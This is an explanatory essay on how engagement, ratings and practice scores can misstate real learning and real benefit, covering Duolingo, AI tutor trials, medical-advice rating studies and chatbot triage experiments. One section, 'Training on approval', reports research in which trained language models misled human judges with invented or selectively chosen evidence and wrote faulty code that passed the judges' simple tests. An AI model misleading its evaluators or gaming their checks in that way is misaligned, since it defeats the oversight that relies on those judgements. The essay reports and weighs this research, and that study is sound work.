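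Duolingo also cites an independent study in Colombia in which app users improved significantly in all four language skills over a semester and university students did not. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two groups can make nearly equal gains even if only one reaches statistical significance.

These studies suggest that people who keep using Duolingo learn from it, but they don't show whether a new version that people use more also teaches them more.

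### Running a company on faster measures

Pajak told High Signal that learning is hard to measure. Duolingo can tell within a couple of weeks whether users come back, but learning takes longer to show. A change may raise learners' accuracy at first but leave them worse off in the long run than a method that starts slowly. Duolingo's most rigorous studies use tests written by others and usually last several months, and even its quicker studies of learning take a few weeks. For most changes, the company therefore relies on other signals, including return visits, time spent and the difficulty of the material learners can handle.

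*Lessons From The Green Owl* (2026), an essay by a Duolingo employee, reports that the company runs an A/B test on every change and generally launches it only if most measures hold steady or improve. According to the essay, the company "almost never" launches a change that increases engagement but hurts learning. However, the learning measures it lists are how fast users move through the course, how long they spend on exercises and how often they answer correctly. These all come from inside the app, and Pajak's warning about accuracy applies to them. In one experiment, lowering the pitch of a character's voice by 5% raised older users' accuracy on listening exercises by 0.3%. Those users may have learned to understand Spanish better, or the exercises may have become easier to hear.

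Duolingo has also overruled its users' complaints. In 2022 it changed its course layout from one that let people choose their next topic to a fixed path that brought back old material at intervals. Users protested online every day, and some threatened to abandon streaks of more than 1,000 days. The employee reports that people nevertheless kept using the app at similar rates and learned at least as much. In the company's own comparison, learners on the new path scored higher in reading and listening than learners on the old layout. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the new path seems to have improved learning even though the most vocal users were unhappy and engagement barely changed.

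Engagement measures can also move in opposite directions. Duolingo used to give free users five "hearts" and take one away for each mistake. It replaced these with an "energy" battery that runs down with use, partly so that it could set harder exercises without punishing errors. The number of active users and the value of subscriptions rose, but total time spent learning fell. The company launched the change anyway and ran dozens of further experiments to win back the lost time. It is unclear whether people learned more or less Spanish as a result, because none of these figures is a test score.

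Pajak and the employee both acknowledge that good teaching can drive people away. Pajak said Duolingo knows of methods that would be very effective but so unpleasant that learners might burn out. The employee writes that the company has largely resisted teaching grammar explicitly and has sometimes stopped its learning scientists from adding verb conjugation exercises. The reasoning is that a feature that helps five people and repels 95 reduces total learning.

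In a February 2026 letter to shareholders, Duolingo's chief executive, Luis von Ahn, wrote that the company would now put teaching better and user growth ahead of short-term revenue (*Form 8-K/A*, 2026). Duolingo had been adding advertisements and subscription prompts to persuade people to pay, which von Ahn believed had partly caused growth in daily users to slow. The company expected to lose more than $50 million in bookings by cutting back on these. It also planned to offer AI conversation practice to about ten times as many learners.

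The company is giving up revenue here, not engagement. The letter's main target is 100 million daily users in 2028, up from 52.7 million at the end of 2025, and it sets no comparable target for those users' speaking ability. The new speaking practice may well improve learning, but the letter doesn't indicate which goal the company would put first if the practice improved learning but reduced daily use.

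Duolingo now estimates learners' proficiency from short conversations with an AI character. This is promising because holding a conversation is much closer to what learners want than tapping on words, and the company can collect the data quickly. The estimate is still a surrogate endpoint, though, so Duolingo would have to check it against independent tests.

### Better practice, worse exams

Practice scores can badly mislead when software does some of the practice. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without help. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

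The researchers randomly assigned classes to three kinds of practice. Some students had only their textbooks and notes. Others also had a plain chat interface to GPT-4, similar to ChatGPT. The rest had a tutor version whose instructions included the correct solutions, common mistakes, and a direction to offer hints without giving away the answer.

| | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28% | 32% |
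| Plain GPT-4 | 42% | 27% |
| GPT-4 tutor | 65% | 32% |

*Shares of available marks. The GPT-4 rows add the estimated effect to the average for students without it.*

Plain GPT-4 raised practice scores by about half and lowered exam scores by 17%. The tutor version more than doubled practice scores and made no detectable difference to exam scores. A school that judged the tools by practice scores would have correctly preferred the tutor to plain GPT-4, but those scores would not have justified concluding that either tool taught more than a textbook.

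Asking the students would not have helped much in measuring what they learned. Those who used plain GPT-4 did not think they had learned less or done worse on the exam, and those who used the tutor version thought they had done significantly better.

Bastani and colleagues found little sign that learning GPT-4's mistakes was the main cause of the students' exam results, although it got the practice problems wrong about half the time. Their estimates imply that on problems plain GPT-4 always solved correctly, it raised practice scores by 36 percentage points but did not improve scores on the matching exam problems. The students' most common message was "What is the answer?", which suggests that many of them were copying.

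The experiment took place at one school, and students sat each exam straight after practising, so it doesn't show what would happen over a year. It also used a model from 2023. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but if copying was the problem, greater accuracy could make it worse.

### Students' ratings of teaching

Students also misjudge how much they are learning from human teachers. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) studied 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard, randomly divided into two groups for two classes. In the first class, one group heard a polished lecture in which the instructor solved example problems, while the other group tried similar problems in small teams before the instructor explained the solutions. The groups switched methods for the second class, and everyone received the same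 handouts.

At the end of each class, the students rated how much they had learned and took a 12-question test, written by someone who had not seen the teaching materials. They scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active classes than after the lectures, roughly the difference between an average student and one who beats two-thirds of the class. But they rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower after the active classes, and said they would prefer all their physics classes to be lectures.

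Deslauriers and colleagues think the students took the effort of struggling with problems as a sign that they were learning badly, while the smooth lecture made them feel they understood. If so, a tutor that makes everything feel easy has an unfair advantage in ratings. The physics problems had answer keys, and the students saw the solutions in both kinds of class, but they could not see how much they would have learned from the other method.

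The size and direction of this bias seem to depend on the students. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group work felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. But the medical students in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* felt they learned more from active sessions than from lectures. The researchers suggest that these students, who already had degrees and a year of medical school, may have been better at judging their own learning. Beginners, who make up much of a language app's audience, are probably worse at it.

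Tests can also mislead if they come too early. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) uses records of 10,534 students at the United States Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to professors in its core courses. Students in the same course take the same exams. In mathematics, each professor marks one question for all students, so a lenient professor can't raise only their own students' grades. Students must also take a set of later courses whatever happens in the first one, so even a future humanities major who had a poor calculus professor has to take Calculus II and six engineering courses.

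Professors whose students did well in introductory calculus tended to get better ratings, but on average their students did worse in later courses. The professor who ranked last for results in later courses ranked sixth in student ratings and seventh for results in the introductory course. Less experienced professors without doctorates tended to get better results in the introductory course and worse results in later courses.

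Carrell and West point out that professors saw the exam in advance and had to decide how much time to spend on what it covered. Teaching to the test would explain the pattern, though the records don't show what happened in the classroom. A language test that Duolingo did not write is less vulnerable to this problem than its own exercises, but only as long as the company doesn't design lessons around the test.

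### Trials of AI tutors

Several trials have found that students like AI tutors and learn more with them. In 2023, researchers at Harvard introduced a self-paced AI tutor in a physics course. Students who used it reported more engagement and motivation, and did better on a test, than those who learned from a professor, according to a *New Yorker* article quoted on a blog by Stefan (2025). *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes* (Vanzo, Pal Chowdhury and Sachan, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which GPT-4 ran interactive homework sessions for high school students learning English. The students were highly satisfied and wanted to keep using it afterwards.

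*AI-Powered Personal Tutors as a Scalable Solution to the 2-Sigma Problem* reports high grades and high satisfaction among pharmacy students at the University of Houston. But it compared classes that had the tutors with earlier classes that didn't, so other differences between the classes could explain the better grades. In some courses, every student who responded agreed that the tutor had improved their understanding, so those responses can't help the university work out which tutor taught more.

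In other studies, the group with the better attitude or higher engagement did worse on the assessment. In *GenAI-Supported Flipped Learning in Preservice Chemistry Teacher Education*, trainee teachers prepared for class either with generative AI or by reading. Those who used AI had a better attitude to learning at the end but designed worse lessons, scored against a set of criteria. *SRLAgent* (2025) tested a game-like study assistant with and without features that help students plan and monitor their own work. Students with these features reported more engagement (4.17 against 3.80) but improved less on the test (1.69 points against 2.53). With about 30 students in the comparison, both differences could easily be due to chance. The paper also gives identical statistical results for the two comparisons, so at least one of them is probably a mistake.

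Short-term gains don't always last either. Tutor CoPilot is an AI system that advises human tutors while they teach. The newsletter article *LLM Support for Tutors* reports that 66% of students passed their lesson tests when their tutors had it, compared with 62% when they didn't. Tutor CoPilot made no significant difference to end-of-year exam results, although two months of use may have been too short to affect them. A meta-analysis of studies in higher education, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no significant difference in effects between shorter and longer interventions, or between different ways of measuring learning. This offers some reassurance about short trials, but an average across many products can hide an exception such as plain GPT-4 in the Turkish school.

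Duolingo researchers Kittredge, Hopman and colleagues (2025), in *Mobile language app learners' self-efficacy increases after using generative AI*, asked 385 learners how confident they were before and after a month of using the app's AI role-plays and explanations. Afterwards, the learners felt better prepared to use French or Spanish in real life. The study did not test their French or Spanish, and it had no comparison group. The students in Turkey were also confident, although they had learned nothing extra. Confidence may still be worth having for its own sake, especially for people too embarrassed to speak.

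### When engagement tracked learning

Time on the app is a poor measure of learning. Among the learners tested by Jiang and colleagues, hours of use were unrelated to French scores and negatively correlated with Spanish scores (−0.26 for reading and −0.31 for listening). Everyone in the study had reached the same point in the course, which took them anywhere from 18 to 1,491 hours. People who found Spanish hard would have needed more hours and probably still scored lower, so the negative correlations don't mean that practice made their Spanish worse.

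Smith and colleagues found no relation between weekly time and gains either. One reason may be that a session continues until the learner has corrected all her mistakes, so learners who make more mistakes spend more time. Another is that learners may repeat easy sessions to collect experience points, the app's reward for activity. *When Gamification Spoils Your Learning* (2022) examined discussions of this sort of problem in Duolingo's forums. Smith and colleagues also required every participant to practise for at least 75 minutes a week, which left less variation in practice time to analyse.

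Completed work was a better measure of learning. In the same study, every 100 extra sessions were associated with 4.7 more points on a vocabulary test, where the average gain was about 7 points. Learners who answered more accurately also did better in reading and speaking. *The effects of frequency, duration, and intensity on L2 learning through Duolingo* (Sudina and Plonsky, 2024) tested 287 learners before and after six months of using Duolingo as they pleased. Total minutes were related to gains in written but not spoken language. How often learners practised and how they worked through the curriculum predicted gains more reliably.

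This somewhat supports Duolingo's interest in getting people to practise every day, although keen learners may practise more often and also learn more for other reasons. A streak is a weaker measure than it looks, because one easy lesson a day keeps it going.

Smith and colleagues also asked learners about their experience. Those who enjoyed the app more made larger gains in speaking and overall proficiency, but those who were more likely to continue did not make significantly larger gains. The study had 48 people and made many comparisons, so both results are tentative. Still, a company that uses return visits to measure learning would want to see the opposite pattern.

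Engagement is also a better guide when learners have to do the work themselves. A Spanish drill requires the learner to answer, whereas a chatbot can supply the answer. Bastani and colleagues' tutor version gave hints instead of solutions, which removed the harm to exam scores. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a study of AI mentoring for disadvantaged students, also suggests that AI can support learning when it focuses on strategy and withholds answers. A log that counts messages or correct solutions would not show whether a student worked through the hints or copied.

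The best argument for engagement is that people who quit learn nothing more from the product. Suppose 100 beginners try each of two versions of an app. One version keeps 20 of them, who gain 15 points each on a test, and the other keeps 40, who gain 10 points each. The more engaging version produces a total gain of 400 points, compared with 300, even though each person who stays learns less. It would stay ahead as long as each of those 40 people gained more than 7.5 points.

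Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of AI*, found evidence of this effect in a trial with 2,440 Belgian secondary students learning about income tax. They randomly assigned students within each class to ordinary materials, a generic chatbot, or a chatbot designed for the local curriculum that adapted to students' answers. The tailored chatbot raised completion by an estimated 9.7 percentage points. It also raised immediate test scores slightly, by 0.06 standard deviations according to the abstract and 0.036 according to the introduction. For students who finished only because they had the tailored chatbot, the estimated benefit two months later was much larger, at 0.36 standard deviations. But that estimate is valid only if the chatbot helped solely by getting them to finish, which seems unlikely because it also gave them personal feedback.

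Only about a quarter of the students completed the test after the lesson, so the results depend heavily on how the researchers handled the missing scores. The paper's results for the generic chatbot are also inconsistent. It reports that this chatbot reduced completion by 5 points, but the raw completion rate was higher with the generic chatbot (23.8%) than with ordinary materials (19.3%). The tailored chatbot had the highest completion rate, 33.5%, whichever result is correct.

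Retention benefits learners most when they would otherwise have stopped learning altogether. The calculation above does not count anything learned by the people who left, though some may have switched to an evening class that taught them more.

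## Experiments that set people's ratings of answers against accuracy

In education, an exam can show that students have misjudged their own learning. Researchers can run a similar check for health or legal questions by having experts score answers for accuracy and asking ordinary people to rate the same answers. Comparing the experts' scores with the ratings shows how strongly correctness affects ratings, which is the quantity v in the rating model above. The method requires questions that experts can settle, so it works better for questions about skin moles than for questions about pensions.

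### Medical answers from doctors and from an AI

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions that people had asked doctors on HealthTap, an online health service, and had the language model GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians marked each AI answer as accurate, maybe accurate or inaccurate. An answer counted as high-accuracy if no physician marked it inaccurate and at most two marked it maybe accurate. 56% of the AI's answers were high-accuracy and 44% low-accuracy.

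The researchers then recruited 300 members of the public for three experiments. In the second, 96 participants each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them. The answers were a random selection from 30 written by doctors, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers.

| | Doctors | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
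| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

*Average ratings from 1 to 5, except in the first row.*

On average, participants rated the low-accuracy AI answers slightly higher than the doctors' answers on all four measures, but none of these differences was statistically significant. They rated the high-accuracy AI answers significantly higher than the doctors' for validity, trust and satisfaction. Their willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly between the three kinds of answer.

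The comparison with doctors is a poor test of whether people can tell good medical advice from bad. Six other physicians who judged the answers without knowing their source found no significant difference in accuracy between the doctors' answers and the AI's as a whole. Three of the original four physicians, who did know the source, marked the AI's answers significantly lower. Some "low-accuracy" answers may therefore have been better than the label suggests. An answer could also get that label if three physicians said "maybe" and one said it was accurate.

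The doctors' answers were also harder to read. One began by copying the patient's question, and several were full of typos. Participants rated their understanding of the doctors' answers at 3.97 out of 5, compared with 4.48 for the low-accuracy AI answers. People can judge clarity for themselves, so this difference probably explains part of the doctors' lower ratings.

Comparing the AI's high-accuracy answers with its low-accuracy ones is more useful. Their satisfaction ratings differed by 0.26 points, about a fifth of a standard deviation, so accuracy seems to have affected ratings only a little. Even this is uncertain, because the two groups of answers were to different questions, and some questions may be easier to answer in a satisfying way.

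### Invented answers and refusals

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write a correct answer and a believable false one for each of 36 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of general knowledge in areas such as health, law and finance. For example, the false answer to the question of whether American lawyers may lie for their clients was that they can sometimes bend the truth.

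The 599 participants, all in the United States, each saw 18 questions. One group got an answer to every question, and half of the answers were true and half invented. In the other groups, the AI refused to answer two or four of the questions, either with a bare statement that it was unable to answer or with a reason, such as having found conflicting information.

Among participants who saw two bare refusals, average satisfaction was 3.75 out of 5 for true answers, 2.98 for invented ones and 1.23 for refusals. The gap between an invented answer and a refusal (1.76 points) was more than twice the gap between a true answer and an invented one (0.77).

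Participants rated the accuracy of true answers at about 3.9 and of invented answers at about 3.1, so they had not simply mistaken the invented answers for true ones. They were more satisfied with an answer they had some doubts about than with no answer. But 3.1 is close to the middle of the scale, and an answer that may well be right can reasonably seem better than nothing. Asking people how satisfied they are with an answer also almost guarantees a low score when there isn't one. At the end of the study, participants were on average neutral about whether they preferred some answer from an AI to none.

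Giving a reason raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 when there were two refusals. With four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not significant. Participants did not rate the other answers of an AI that sometimes refused as more accurate than those of an AI that always answered, so there was no sign over 18 questions that admitting ignorance builds trust.

The effect of refusals on ratings also depended on when the researchers asked. Average satisfaction across all 18 responses was 3.38 in the group that always got an answer and 3.21 in the group that got two refusals with reasons, a barely significant difference. But when participants rated the AI as a whole afterwards, on qualities such as trustworthiness and usefulness, the five groups did not differ significantly. A company that collects a rating after every answer would therefore see more reason to avoid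 refusals than one that surveys users at the end.

People who dislike uncertainty were an exception, rating the AI that never refused 0.41 points higher overall than the ones that did. They were also somewhat worse at telling true answers from invented ones, so the users who most want an answer may be less able than others to judge it.

### How often current models guess

A model trained on these satisfaction scores would be rewarded more for guessing than for refusing, even if every guess were wrong. A scoring system can instead penalise errors, as in AA-Omniscience, a test run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025). Its main index gives a model one point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for declining. Under this rule, guessing raises a model's expected score only when the guess is more likely to be right than wrong.

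The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate". Of the questions that a model does not answer correctly, this is the share that it answers wrongly instead of declining, so a model that never declined would have a rate of 100%. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the rate at 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its GPT-6 Astra.

A rough calculation combining these figures with the satisfaction scores starts with two hypothetical models that each answer 100 of 200 questions correctly, one with a hallucination rate of 92% and the other 51%.

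| | Rate of 92% | Rate of 51% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong answers | 92 | 51 |
| Refusals | 8 | 49 |
| Average satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Correct answers minus wrong ones | 8 | 49 |

*Satisfaction assumes 3.75 for a correct answer, 2.98 for a wrong one and 1.23 for a refusal, as in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues.*

The model that guesses more gets higher ratings while giving 41 more wrong answers. This calculation assumes that people would rate answers to expert-level questions the same way they rated answers to general-knowledge questions. They may not, but the model that guesses less would rank higher only if people were less satisfied with a wrong answer than with a refusal.

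Developers can reduce guessing without making a model less knowledgeable. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra's lower rate of guessing did not reduce its accuracy. People also don't always prefer the model that guesses more. According to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers more often than its rivals and admitted ignorance less often. Yet in April 2026 it ranked only seventh for text on Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous answers. The models differ in many other ways, so this ranking doesn't show that voters dislike guessing.

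### Training on approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when training pushes a model towards answers that people approve of. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they trained one small language model to answer questions about long stories and another to write computer programs. For each story question, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. A separate model, trained to imitate human judgements, supplied the reward.

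Human judges then had three minutes to decide which answer about a story was right, with the story in front of them, or ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. A correct judgement about a story earned them $3 and an incorrect one only $1.50.

Training barely changed how often the models were right, but judges approved of their work more often. When the reward came from general human preferences, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points for story questions, and the share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. With a reward model built for the story task, judges were wrong about the trained model's answers 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. The trained model often supported wrong answers with invented or carefully selected evidence.

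A pilot study had found that judges typically tried two or three simple tests on a program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. After training, approval of its programs rose by 14.3 points, and the model more often produced faulty programs that passed the judges' own tests.

Later work has weakened the story result considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that training had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The model that supplied the reward did not see the story, so it could reward an answer only for sounding right.

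Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two story experiments with a newer model and gave both models the full text. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it did not fall as the reward rose, whereas in the original set-up it had. They did not repeat the human judging. In the programming experiment, about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut off in training, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of that result.

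In a reply published with the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen and colleagues say that cutting long texts is common in training, and that they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose because real people don't have time to check every answer against a long article. The original paper did not mention this choice and presented the set-up as standard practice. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training on human approval makes models misleading, though Chandna and colleagues still consider that a real risk.

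Across the two studies, the same training method improved accuracy a great deal when both models had the story, but hardly at all when the text needed to check an answer was missing. A developer can supply the missing text of a story but not a missing biopsy result, so for questions about moles, the original set-up, with the text missing, may be closer to reality than the corrected one.

### Consumer tests and surveys of trust

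For *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice*, the British consumer organisation Which? tested six AI tools that people actually use. In September 2025, researchers asked the tools 40 questions about money, law, health, and consumer rights and travel. Experts, including staff from Which?'s money and legal helplines, marked the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, including whether they gave suitable warnings.

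Perplexity scored highest, at 71%, followed by Google's AI Overviews (70%), Gemini (69%), Copilot (68%), ChatGPT (64%) and Meta AI (55%). AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, appeared for only 28 of the questions, so Which? adjusted their score. An accurate answer could lose marks for being unclear or lacking a warning, so a score of 64% doesn't mean that 36% of the answers were wrong.

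Some of the errors could have been expensive. One question was how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a tax-free British savings account, when the real allowance was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot did not correct the mistake and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax rules. A user could have checked the limit in a minute, but someone who believed it was £25,000 had no reason to. Gemini advised withholding money from a builder who had done a bad job. Which? warns that this could put the customer in breach of contract, which is harder to check without knowing some law.

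Which? also surveyed 4,189 British adults. About half used AI to search for information, and 47% of those trusted the results to a "great" or "reasonable" extent, compared with 65% of frequent users. ChatGPT was the most widely used tool but came second to last in the test, so popularity was a poor guide to these scores. Most people had probably never compared the six tools, though, and ChatGPT may have been better at other things they used it for.

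Which? calls the gap between trust and quality a "worrying mismatch", but its two studies can't measure that gap precisely. The people surveyed did not see the answers in the test, and there is no agreed level of trust that people should place in a tool that scores 64%. The test also didn't compare the tools with human advisers. The scores are for the tools as they were in September 2025, and every company involved has since released newer models.

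An experiment with 500 people offers better evidence that trust can be misplaced. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, first tested how well participants understood how LLMs work. Among those who then saw only a standard disclaimer, people with less knowledge trusted LLMs more on health and were more confident about when to rely on them. Explaining the risks in more detail reduced trust by 0.45 standard deviations, but on average it did not make people more confident about when to rely on an LLM. Lower trust is an improvement only if people become more doubtful of bad answers in particular, which the experiment did not measure.

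### Rating an answer without having to live with it

The participants in these experiments rated answers to other people's questions, while users of a live chatbot rate answers to their own. Shekar and colleagues asked participants to imagine being the patient, but none of them had the headache or the coughing baby described in the questions. A real patient might read more carefully and notice that the advice did not fit her symptoms. She might also be frightened and more easily persuaded by reassurance. Ratings in real use could be either more or less accurate than they were in the experiment.

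Wen and colleagues paid their judges for accuracy, and many still accepted wrong answers. However, a $1.50 difference in pay is a small stake compared with a missed melanoma, and someone worried about a mole can spend longer on the answer than the three minutes the judges had.

The participants in these experiments also never acted on the advice. They only said whether they would follow it, which is easy to say without a real decision to make. Accuracy is also only a proxy for benefit, because users may ignore a wrong answer or misunderstand a correct one. To measure benefit more directly, researchers have to score what people decide to do after using an AI.

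For many personal questions, experts can't score answers for accuracy. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Gives Advice*, studied replies to 50 people who had asked for help with self-discipline on Reddit. Teachers, fitness coaches, counsellors and others used to giving advice ranked the replies without knowing who had written them. They ranked replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the most popular human comments, and the gap widened when they considered long-term benefit. They preferred GPT-4o to GPT-5 on every quality except sycophancy, where GPT-5 did slightly better.

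GPT-4o may have given better advice, or its replies may have been more pleasant to read. The raters' opinions on long-term benefit don't show which, because they were predictions about strangers, and nobody checked whether the people who had asked for help became more disciplined.

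## Experiments that score the health and investment choices people make with AI

Some researchers have scored people's choices instead of their ratings. They let people discuss a case with an AI, ask what they would do, and compare their choices with those of experts. The cases are invented, so the choices have no real consequences.

### Ten medical scenarios

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action in each, choosing from self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema with friends. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed conditions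 that might explain the symptoms, and the researchers combined their lists.

Participants imagined that they were the patient, chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three groups could each chat with a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group.

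When the researchers gave the models alone the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did.

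The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right action, and all of them tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. The chatbots also made people worse at working out what might be wrong, but choosing the right action probably matters more to a patient, because someone with a bleed around the brain can call an ambulance without knowing what the condition is called.

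Part of the gap between the models and their users may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so naming more conditions gave more chances to match, and chatbot users named only 1.33 on average. The scoring is less of a problem for the comparison with the control group, who answered the same questions under the same instructions.

### Where the information was lost

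The transcripts show that relevant conditions disappeared at two points.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| In the model's messages to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Some of the first loss occurred because people left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 the first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario did not tell the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The models also made mistakes. One recommended calling a partial US phone number and then, in the same conversation, the Australian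 emergency line.

The second loss occurred when a model mentioned a relevant condition but the participant left it out of the final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were relevant. Of the conditions that participants listed, 38.7% were relevant, which is only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random. People who can barely tell a chatbot's good suggestions from its bad ones are unlikely to tell them apart when they rate its answers.

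Two participants given the headache scenario both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important warning sign, although Bean and colleagues treat the difference in advice as an example of inconsistency. A doctor would have asked the first participant how the headache started. That participant received a calm, plausible answer and had no reason to suspect that one more detail would have changed it.

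*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, a 2026 paper that builds on this experiment, uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between what patients say and the information a model needs. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. In a classic study that the paper cites, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the history matched their final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients. A chatbot that took a proper history would also have longer conversations, and a company could not tell from message counts alone whether the extra messages were useful questions or padding.

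### Exams and simulated patients

A company that distrusts its users' ratings could instead test its model cheaply on medical exam questions or on patients simulated by another model. Bean and colleagues checked whether either test would have predicted how well their participants did.

The exam consisted of 236 questions from MedQA, a collection based on medical licensing exams, that covered the same conditions as the scenarios. In 56 of 60 comparisons, the models scored higher on these questions than participants did on the scenarios. In several cases a model answered more than 80% of the exam questions correctly while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded. Exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with participants' results, so they did little to predict which scenarios participants would find difficult.

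The simulated patients were copies of GPT-4o instructed to act as patients with no medical knowledge. They did better than the real participants on both measures, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and choosing the right action in 57.3%. They were also much too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did.

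When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another for choosing a course of action, people scored only 2 to 3 points higher, with wide margins of error. If the simulation had predicted people's choices perfectly, people would also have scored 10 points higher. For naming conditions, there was no relation between the simulated patients' scores and people's scores.

An exam question usually contains the facts a candidate needs, so it can't show what happens when a patient leaves one out. The way a test presents a case seems to matter even when no people are involved. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, another 2026 paper, argues this about tests of how well models judge urgency. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, UCSF CODEX describes a study in which ChatGPT Health judged urgency more accurately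 when the case included vital signs or laboratory results, which most people who ask a chatbot about a headache at home don't have.

### What participants thought of the chatbots

After the scenarios, participants said how likely they were to recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes. GPT-4o users were significantly more likely to recommend them than the control group, even though they had been worse at naming relevant conditions and no better at choosing what to do. Llama 3 and Command R+ users were about as likely to as the control group. Participants didn't know which model they had used, so GPT-4o's fame doesn't explain the difference.

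The recommendations may still have reflected some real difference between the chatbots, since GPT-4o's users named slightly more relevant conditions on average than Command R+'s users. Ratings could therefore identify the best of three chatbots without showing that a search engine would have served people as well or better.

Participants tended to be more confident in their judgement of urgency when it was correct. But the GPT-4o group was about as confident overall as the control group, so average confidence would not have shown that one group was worse at identifying conditions.

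These survey answers are only rough evidence of satisfaction. Most of the control group had not used an LLM in the experiment, so they must have based their recommendations largely on earlier experience or reputation.

### Newer models and later trials

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and far better models have since replaced the three they tested. In *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, EMARKETER reports a more recent study in which Gemini answered 97.4% of US licensing exam questions correctly and GPT scored 88.0% on realistic healthcare scenarios. The models earned these scores without patients, and in the 2024 experiment such scores poorly predicted how well people did with a model's help. A newer model might still help people more if it asked better questions or made its main suggestion harder to miss, but testing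 this would require repeating the experiment with people.

A much larger trial in China used somewhat newer models. According to the registry entry for *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, Huazhong University of Science and Technology ran the trial between April and July 2025 and enrolled 6,360 adults, each of whom read one of 48 short cases. Working without help, participants first listed up to three possible causes and chose how soon to seek care. They then answered again using either a DeepSeek model or a search engine. The registry lists the trial as completed but gives no results.

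The design has an advantage over the British one because it compares each person's answers before and after using the tool, which shows what they already knew and how much the tool changed it. One weakness is that the researchers excluded people in the search group who finished in under three minutes, but people in the DeepSeek group who finished in under six. Conversations with a chatbot may take longer, but the stricter limit could still remove more careless people from the DeepSeek group and make the chatbot look better than it is.

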